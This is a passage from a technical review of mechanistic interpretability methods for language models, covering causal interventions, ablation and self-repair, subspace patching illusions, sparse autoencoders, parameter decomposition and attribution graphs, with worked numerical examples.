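$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{network's answer after swap } n = \text{algorithm's answer after swap } n\big].$$

This is a more demanding test than ablation, because the network has to produce a particular new answer instead of just failing.

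The variable may not sit in any one neuron or head. Distributed alignment search looks for it in a subspace by learning an orthogonal matrix $R$, which can rotate the activation into new coordinates. It replaces the first $k$ of the base's new coordinates with the source's, leaves the others alone and rotates back, which is the same kind of subspace swap as with the character count. The network's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts only $R$, to make the algorithm's answer $y_n$ as probable as possible after each swap:

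$$L = -\sum_n \log p\big(y_n \mid \text{base}_n, \text{swap}_n\big).$$

Méloux and colleagues point out that the accuracy score relies on the assumption that different variables of the algorithm occupy separate activations. In real networks, the variables may share activations.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis about a circuit at once. The hypothesis specifies which properties of the input each part of the circuit depends on. The researcher replaces every activation with one from another input that should be equivalent according to the hypothesis, and checks whether the model behaves as before.

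In the Nobel example, the hypothesis is that the head passes the neuron information only about the first word. The researcher can therefore take this signal from a run on "Nobel" followed by a random word, the signal about the second word from a run on a random word followed by "Peace", and everything outside the circuit from unrelated text. If the model still predicts "Prize" after many such replacements, the result supports the hypothesis, because the replacements would have exposed a missing dependency.

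Passing the test is more informative when the replacements are more extensive. A hypothesis that every part depends on every detail of the input permits no replacements, so it passes automatically.

### Compensation after ablation

Compensation like that of the backup heads in the Mary and John circuit also occurs elsewhere. McGrath and colleagues studied it in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. For most layers and prompts, removing an attention layer lowered the logit of the leading answer by less than the layer's direct effect. They had expected a drop at least that large, and usually larger, because later layers also lose the removed layer's output. Instead, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together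 restored about 70% of the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected as the cause of backup behaviour, cannot be its general cause.

Ablation can miss a component that contributes to the output. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to a logit. In one network, a later MLP always cancels whatever the layer adds, so the total is 0 with or without the layer. In another, a backup component adds 2 only when the layer is missing, so the total is 2 with or without it. Ablating the layer changes neither total, even though the layer was the source of the answer in the second network.

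Rushing and Nanda extended the finding to single heads and ordinary text. They measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair has been found in many later heads across several models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

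Part of it needs no backup at all. If $S$ is the size by which the final normalisation divides before the ablation and $S'$ the size afterwards, removing a head in the last layer changes the logit by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If the logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$, so normalisation alone has repaired 0.19. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair, and they doubt that the rest has a single explanation.

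Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. On their account, the compensating parts were opposing the removed part all along, and ablation merely releases that opposition, much like the cancelling MLP in the example above. They tested this in four models that judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They changed the dose in those neurons and measured the contribution $E$ of later neurons and directions, which followed

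$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A negative $\gamma$ means the later part works against the signal. For example, if $\text{own} = 0$ and $\gamma = -1$, the later part contributes −1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal is absent and +1 when the signal is reversed. The contribution of a backup that switches on would instead stay flat and then jump.

Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of the range. In the Mary and John circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal. These results are good evidence against sudden switches in these tasks, but they don't yet explain the irregular results on ordinary text. The proportions may also not hold elsewhere,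 because Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions for having weights that promote or suppress words about truth.

Ablation is still useful because compensation is usually incomplete, so ablating an important part tends to have a detectable effect. Researchers can also compare the direct effect with the total effect to see when other parts have responded.

### The subspace dispute

Intervening on a learned subspace can change the output as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and later layers read only the second. The activation is $(1, 0)$ on prompt A and $(-1, 0)$ on prompt B. The first coordinate distinguishes the prompts but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, since it is 0 on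 both prompts.

Now patch from A into B along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, so

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\, v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second coordinate has become 1, which changes the output. The patch has used information from the disconnected coordinate to activate the dormant one, which the model does not do on either prompt. Patching the whole activation would have given $(1, 0)$ and left the output unchanged.

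Each MLP in GPT-2 small compresses 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. This leaves plenty of room for the illusion. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search on the Mary and John task and found a direction in one MLP that seemed to encode the position of a name, although the MLP as a whole contributed almost nothing. They also connect the illusion to fact editing, since a rank-one edit can work by activating a dormant direction. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had not found them.

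Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its subspaces.

The definition is hard to apply on its own, because a useful direction may also have a disconnected part. If the activations were $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, patching along the same diagonal would give $(1, 1)$, the state the model reaches by itself, and there would be no illusion. Comparing the subspace patch with a patch of the whole activation distinguishes this case from an illusion. Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace patching. They found a direction for name position in the residual stream and confirmed its role by tracing how other parts of the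 circuit wrote and read it, which is much better evidence than a change in the output alone.

### Alignment maps that fit anything

Distributed alignment search allows only linear changes of coordinates, a restriction that the definition of causal abstraction does not require. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under a few further assumptions. The most important are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for every output, each layer has some activation that produces it. In effect, the change of coordinates can identify the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer itself and select an activation that produces that answer.

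For the Mary and John task, Sutter and colleagues proposed an algorithm with one variable, which records the order of the names. In their experiments, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy with a flexible nonlinear map, even on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A perfect score therefore gives no information about the network unless the researcher also limits the map.

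One response is to keep the map linear. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps approached a perfect score only once training was complete, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. But this approach assumes that the model represents the variable linearly, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. Another response is to require that the alignment generalise to new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed. Researchers can also run the same search on a randomly initialised network to see what the map can learn by itself, as a control task does for a probe. An alignment that is simple, generalises and fails on the random network is hard to attribute to the map alone.

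### What an intervention establishes

Hu, Jiang and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role. An example they take from neuroscience also shows that a part can be relevant without being necessary. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the region, the song eventually recovers. Neither experiment reveals what the region computes.

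To conclude that part of a model affects its output, a researcher needs one intervention that has a larger effect than a suitable control. That effect may still depend on a state that the model never enters without intervention, as with the dormant direction.

A researcher can conclude that the model needs the part only if the behaviour fails when the part is removed. The result depends on which other parts are left in place. The OR network still works if either A or B is removed, but fails if both are. The result also depends on what replaces the part. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching any one of several parts can reverse a decision even when removing any one of them does not. Suppose two parts each contribute −0.5 to a score, and a negative score means "no". Removing one leaves −0.5, so the answer is still "no". Replacing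 its contribution with +1 from another prompt gives +0.5, so the answer becomes "yes".

To conclude that the part performs a named operation, the researcher has to rule out other operations with the same effect. For example, if removing a head lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 2, the head might copy "Mary" or suppress "John". Removing a copying head lowers the logit of "Mary", while removing a suppressing head raises the logit of "John". The researcher can then patch in the head's output from a prompt where the right answer is "Alice" and the repeated name is still "John". A copying head will now raise the logit of "Alice", while a suppressing head will still lower the logit of "John".

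## Decompositional methods

Researchers decompose activations or weights when the architecture's own parts make poor units. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, require that unrelated concepts never map to the same unit, because an explanation that uses a shared unit is ambiguous. Patches of a picture roughly meet this requirement because an object occupies a compact region. Words don't meet it, because one word can have several roles. In "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal", the token "Socrates" is a name, the subject of a premise and a variable in an argument. A researcher who learns only that the token mattered can't tell which of these the model used. Neurons can also combine unrelated concepts. Decompositional methods instead learn new units from data. The researcher chooses how many units to learn, and the units found depend on the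 training objective.

### Principal components and their limit

Barez and colleagues trace the use of principal component analysis in this field back to Elman, who used it in 1991 to follow the internal state of a small recurrent network as it read sentences word by word. The method finds the direction along which activations vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to all the previous ones. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so the method returns at most 768 for the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small.

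Because principal components are orthogonal, they also cannot match all the features when feature directions overlap. For example, if activations are sums of two features with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, whose strengths vary independently with equal variance, the principal components point along the sum of the two directions, $(1.6, 0.8)$, and their difference, $(0.4, -0.8)$, so neither component matches a feature.

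Independent component analysis doesn't require orthogonal directions. It looks for components with statistically independent strengths, so it can often recover both directions in this example. However, its standard form inverts a square matrix, which also limits it to $d$ components. Non-negative matrix factorisation represents non-negative activations as combinations of non-negative parts. It permits more than $d$ parts, but the extra parts can't improve the reconstruction because the $d$ original axes already reconstruct every activation perfectly.

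A linear autoencoder, like the residual stream, also lacks a preferred set of directions. Its decoder can undo any invertible change of coordinates, so very different directions give the same output. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that the best linear autoencoders all keep the same subspace, while the training procedure determines which directions describe it. A method needs an extra requirement to obtain more directions than dimensions and a reason to prefer one set over another. Sparse autoencoders require that few latents be active at once.

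### Encoding an activation by hand

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the encoder and decoder as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that this latent adds to the reconstruction. In the earliest version for language models, $\sigma$ is the ReLU and training minimises

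$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of using latents.

Take three latents in a plane, with no decoder bias and

$$W_{\text{enc}} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_{\text{enc}} = \begin{pmatrix} -20 \\ -20 \\ -20 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{dec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For $x = (3, 4)$, the encoder matrix gives $(15, 20, 25)$. Adding the bias gives $(-5, 0, 5)$, and the ReLU leaves $(0, 0, 5)$. The decoder multiplies the third direction by 5 and returns $(3, 4)$.

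| Activation | Before the ReLU | Latents | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5, −20, −5 | 5, 0, 0 | (5, 0) |
| (0, 5) | −20, 5, 0 | 0, 5, 0 | (0, 5) |
| (3, 4) | −5, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) |

Three latents share two dimensions here, and each activation needs only one latent. The latent values $(3, 4, 0)$ would also reconstruct $(3, 4)$ exactly, but their penalty is $7\lambda$ instead of $5\lambda$, so training favours the single latent.

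This encoder works only for activations of length 5. It turns $(4, 0)$ into zero and $(6, 0)$ into $(10, 0)$, because the same weights and bias determine both whether a latent is active and how strongly. The penalty causes another error, called shrinkage. If only the third latent can respond to $(3, 4)$, with activation $a$, the loss is $(5 - a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = 5 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the activation is 4.5 instead of 5, so the reconstruction is too short.

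Most newer variants change $\sigma$ to avoid these errors. Gated autoencoders compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. JumpReLU keeps a score unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. If the encoder takes the inner product with each decoder direction, the scores for $(3, 4)$ are 3, 4 and 5, and a threshold of 4.5 leaves the correct $(0, 0, 5)$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and needs no penalty. With $k = 1$, it encodes both $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ correctly. BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.

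### What sparsity rewards

Training an autoencoder to use few active latents can produce latents that combine several features. In the example, the model may have only two features, along the axes, which happen to be present at strengths 3 and 4, but training would still favour the third latent. Leask and colleagues describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can learn six latents and use two for a blue square. A larger one can learn all nine combinations and use one, which is sparser but adds no information. When two features always occur together, reconstruction can't reliably separate them without further assumptions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

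Hierarchies lead to absorption. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words that start with S, which fails to activate on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" already includes part of the S latent's direction. The S latent then looks correct on every text that activates it but misses some of the words it should detect.

Making the dictionary larger may split a mixed latent into cleaner ones, such as one for river banks and one for investment banks, but this doesn't work for every concept. Zhang and colleagues prove that if other inputs lie between a concept's members, no finite set of ReLU latents can pick out the concept by all being active. For example, if a concept consists of the points −1 and 1 on a line, every ReLU latent that is active at both is also active at 0, which is outside the concept.

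### Reconstructing a computation

An autoencoder trained on an MLP's output describes the result of a computation and leaves out what the MLP did to its input. A transcoder reads the input $h^{\text{in}}$ and predicts the output $h^{\text{out}}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad h^{\text{out}} \approx W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}.$$

A latent's encoder weights specify what it responds to in the MLP's input, and its decoder weights specify what it contributes to the MLP's output. Related methods read from or write to several layers.

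| Method | What the latents read | What they reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place | The same activations |
| Transcoder | The input of one MLP | The output of that MLP |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at one layer | Part of the MLP output at that layer and every later one |
| Crosscoder | Activations at several layers, or in two models | All of those activations |

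A crosscoder can represent a feature that persists through ten layers with one latent, where ten separate autoencoders would each learn their own. Researchers also train crosscoders on two models at once to find out which latents the models share. In a cross-layer transcoder, the latents $z^{(k)}$ of all layers up to $\ell$ contribute to the prediction for layer $\ell$:

$$\hat h^{\text{out},(\ell)} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{out}}^{(k \to \ell)} z^{(k)} + b^{(\ell)}.$$

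This keeps a feature that several MLPs reinforce in one piece, and it makes the graphs that researchers build from such latents shorter.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that these replacements have a different mathematical form from the network, so they may match its outputs without computing them the same way. Suppose an MLP squares its input, which is always 0 or 1 in the training data. A transcoder that copies the input reconstructs the output perfectly on that data, but given the input 2, it returns 2 while the network returns 4.

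### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an attribution-based version that writes a network's list of weights as a sum of components $P_1, \dots, P_C$. The method defines the network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behaviour per input. Each component is as long as the original list, so storing all $C$ of them takes $C$ times as much memory as the model.

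*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of products of two vectors,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad u_c v_c^{\top} x = (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c.$$

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a later method of the same family, interprets $v_c$ as the direction a component reads and $u_c$ as the direction it writes. Singular value decomposition also gives a matrix this form, but its directions are orthogonal, so it returns no more components than the matrix has dimensions. It also doesn't account for what the rest of the network does with the result.

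To decide which pieces the network uses, a second network predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every piece at every token. Training then multiplies each piece by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A piece with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with importance 0 may have any strength. Another term in the loss pushes the importances towards zero. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models.

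Testing many combinations of strengths is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces together. Suppose one piece adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so both count as important. The test also discourages unnecessary splitting. If ten near-copies of one mechanism could each do its work alone, marking only one as important would fail the test, even though it looks efficient, because switching on the other nine at half strength would make the output about 5.5 times too large.

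Bushnaq and colleagues extended the method to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They also chose some values of $r_c$ by searching for the combination that did the most damage. Of the 38,912 pieces they allowed, 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. When they varied the number of allowed pieces from half to four times that of the main run, between 6,500 and 7,000 remained in use, by the measure they used for this test. By contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

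The pieces can also span several attention heads. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece are important at nearly every token, and in several heads they interact most strongly over short distances. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces hardly changed it. This is good evidence that heads share a function. Bushnaq and colleagues do not call this superposition, a term they reserve for layers whose heads carry out more computations than there are heads.

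The reconstruction is much less complete than one might infer from the counts. The model's average prediction loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when the unimportant pieces were given random strengths and to 2.94 when only the important pieces were kept, a loss the model had reached after about 12% of its training. Damaging strengths found by a 20-step search did moderate harm, but those found by a 160-step search destroyed the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues consider complete robustness undesirable, though they leave open how much is enough. Their decomposition beat transcoders on the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy when each method used its usual training objective, but not when the objectives matched.

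The network that predicts the importances is also large. Based on its reported dimensions, it has over 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model being analysed.

### Training a model to be sparse

Researchers can avoid decomposition by training a model whose own parts are easier to use as units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues compared models whose weights were mostly zero with dense models of similar prediction loss. Circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Ablating only the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

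*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes single weights as its unit of analysis. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense transformers.

These results concern models trained for study. Gao and colleagues connected such models to ordinary ones by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate activations between the two at each layer. Training requires every mixture of sparse and dense layers to predict text well. Barez and colleagues describe a compromise: fine-tuning a language model together with its sparse autoencoder while keeping the decoder directions nearly at right angles to each other. Each activation then has a unique description, but the model being described is again a changed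 one.

### Missing and compound latents

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the model's true features. Leask and colleagues tested whether such a list would be complete and its entries indivisible. They trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A latent that improves the reconstruction adds information the smaller dictionary lacks, while one that worsens it duplicates information the smaller dictionary already covers.

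Latents usually improved the reconstruction if their cosine similarity (the inner product of two directions of length one) to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, summarise the result as about a third of the larger dictionary's latents missing from the smaller one. Between the two smallest dictionaries, the share was 657 of 1,536 latents, or 43%. One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". On texts that activated it, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

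Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are indivisible by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary. It represented each direction with about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

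The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small dictionary trained directly on the model, which supports the view that large dictionaries contain many combinations. But the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein.

### Different random seeds

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed and paired up their latents. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared. In dictionaries of 32,000 latents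 trained on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% appeared in only one of nine dictionaries.

Latents not shared between runs tended to have worse descriptions, but many were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A dictionary may therefore omit features that another run would have found. Overlap between runs was lower for larger dictionaries and higher with longer training.

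In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

| Variant | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
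|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The choice of variant therefore accounts for much of the disagreement between seeds, and the most stable variant reconstructs the activations least well. With TopK, about 8% of latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens of training. But removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable latents also responded more often to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

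Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region. If a model places the seven weekdays on a circle, several sets of directions in that plane describe them about equally well, and the random seed may determine which set an autoencoder learns. In a synthetic test with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, autoencoders almost always recovered the 80 features that had no special arrangement. The other 20 lay in one plane, and the latents learned for them reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

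In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run also described the unstable latents in another run well. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic case because the unstable latents have an effective dimension of more than 450, around 60% of the full 768. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a vector's squared length on average. Gerasimov and colleagues say their mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

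### Dictionaries for untrained models

If latents reflect what a model learned, an untrained model should not have similar ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model describe latents and scored the descriptions. Trained and random models had similar scores in many settings, especially among the larger models. The scores fell to about chance when they replaced each token's vector with fresh noise at every occurrence.

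The noise result suggests an explanation. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for "Paris" and a language model can describe it accurately. Latents can therefore have good descriptions even when the dictionary mostly records the input. Heap and colleagues did find, by counting the distinct tokens that activated each latent, that latents became less tied to single tokens with depth in trained models but not in random ones.

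Stability across seeds distinguishes trained models from randomly initialised ones better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their test on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents' descriptions could still score highly. A latent that reappears across seeds is therefore more likely to reflect something the model learned.

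### Sensitivity, redundancy and usefulness

Researchers usually name a latent after texts that activate it, but this doesn't show how often similar texts fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts resembling those that activated a latent, and counted how many also activated it. They used a dictionary of a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 latents with very good descriptions, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

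Flaws in the new texts do not seem to explain the failures. Human judges, who did not know the source of each text, rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. Only 6% of the well-described latents had this problem, but Tian and colleagues had first excluded most of the dictionary, chiefly rare latents and those that did not activate on shortened examples. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in all seven variants they tested.

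Zhang and Wang found that an average over all latents can also hide problems in the ones that matter most. They measure a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation,

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}.$$

Across hundreds of dictionaries with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input. The most dominant latents were harder to interpret and more redundant, meaning that other latents had nearly the same decoder direction. An explanation that uses the strongest latents on a prompt may therefore rely on the dictionary's least interpretable and most redundant latents.

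Better reconstruction does not guarantee better results on practical tasks, according to SAEBench results cited by Barez and colleagues. SAEBench's tests include detecting known concepts and removing unwanted knowledge. Replacing activations with their reconstructions also worsens the performance of large models. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, replacing one layer's activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents reduced the model's performance to the level it had reached with 10% of its training compute.

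Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that many of these tests concern the wrong use. Barez and colleagues recommend probes or distributed alignment search when the researcher already knows which concept to look for, and see open-ended exploration as the purpose of sparse autoencoders. Peng and colleagues took the same position in the title of an earlier paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts* (2025). Leask and colleagues also consider the dictionaries useful despite their results, and advise researchers to try several sizes for each task.

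The reply is convincing when researchers treat latents as hypotheses. They can test an unexpected latent on new texts or by intervention, and it remains useful even though another seed would have produced a different list. The reply does not support conclusions drawn from a missing latent. If no latent responds to harmful requests, the model may still represent them, since the dictionary may be too small or another seed might have found such a latent.

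## Claims about one example or a class of examples

A unit's effect varies from input to input, whether the unit comes from the architecture or from a learned dictionary. The claim "this head matters for the task" can so mean three different things. Let $s(x)$ be the drop in logit difference on input $x$ when a researcher replaces the head's activation, and let $\tau$ be the smallest drop that counts as an effect.

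| Claim | Form |
|---|---|
| The head matters on this input. | $s(x_0) \ge \tau$ |
| The head matters on average over a distribution $D$. | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[s(x)] \ge \tau$ |
| The head matters on every member of a class $C$. | $s(x) \ge \tau$ for all $x \in C$ |

The second and third are both claims about a class of examples, but the third is much stronger. An average of at least $\tau$ guarantees only that at least one input reaches $\tau$. The three patterns below have the same average.

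| Effect on half of the inputs | Effect on the other half | Average | Coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.1 |

Barez and colleagues propose the measures in the last two columns. Coverage is the share of inputs with an effect of at least $\tau$ in either direction (here $\tau = 0.25$). Consistency, which they define for paraphrases of the same input, is $1 - \text{Var}(s)/\mathbb{E}[s^2]$. In the third pattern, removing the head improves the answer on half of the inputs, but coverage doesn't show this because it ignores the sign of the effect. For this reason, a paper that reports an average should also report the spread.

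A sample can refute a claim about every member of a class, but it can't easily establish such a claim. If 1% of the class are exceptions, a random sample of 100 inputs will miss all of them 37% of the time.

A "global" claim can be about every input or about the average over inputs. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study which parts of an input are enough to fix a model's answer. Under their strict definition, a global explanation must work for every input, so it often has to include nearly the whole input. Under their probabilistic definition, it only has to work on average.

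They also prove that an explanation of a single prediction can be harder to compute than one averaged over all inputs. Suppose a classifier with two switches as input answers "yes" unless the first is on and the second is off. When both are on, the answer is "yes", and a random input gives the same answer with probability 0.75. Fixing the first switch as on lowers this probability to 0.5, so fixing more of the input can make the answer less certain. But fixing the first switch at its actual value raises the average probability over all inputs from 0.625 to 0.75. Fixing more of the input never lowers such an average, which makes a minimal explanation easier to find.

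A claim about one input is also a counterfactual claim about whether the prompt would have received a different answer if the activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues place counterfactuals above average effects on Pearl's ladder and consider them largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Part of this difficulty disappears in a neural network, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. It is harder to find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognised the request as harmful, because the researcher must first know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm.

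### How an attribution graph works

The main method for explaining a single prediction in terms of learned latents is the attribution graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. The method starts with a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. The researchers built one for an 18-layer model and one for Claude Haiku 3.5. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of text prompts, which was limited to prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

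A replacement model that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so it is corrected for each prompt. The correction adds the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction, and freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model reproduces every logit exactly, but only because it was built to, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

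With these values frozen, latents affect one another linearly. If latent $s$ has activation $a_s$ and connects to latent $t$ with weight $w_{s \to t}$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

and the input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a latent that promotes "Austin" receives 2 from a "Texas" latent (activation 4, weight 0.5), 1.2 from a "say a capital" latent and 0.6 from an error node, which stands for part of the correction. The total is 3.8. If the latent's threshold is 3, it is active, but without "Texas" its input would be 1.8 and it would be off.

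Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the explanation stops wherever it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much this matters with the replacement score, the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. They rescale the absolute sizes of the edges into each node to add up to 1, then multiply them along every path. Suppose 0.6 of the answer's input comes from one latent and 0.4 from an error node, and half of that latent's input comes from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is then $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$.

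A full graph can have millions of edges, so pruning keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the answer. This usually removes about nine in ten nodes and lowers completeness, a score that gives partial credit, by about 20%. On one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and the default settings reduced it to 55 nodes and lowered its completeness to 0.70.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

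In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". They sorted the latents in the graph into groups by hand. "Dallas" led to "Texas", which combined with "say a capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a path that bypassed "Texas".

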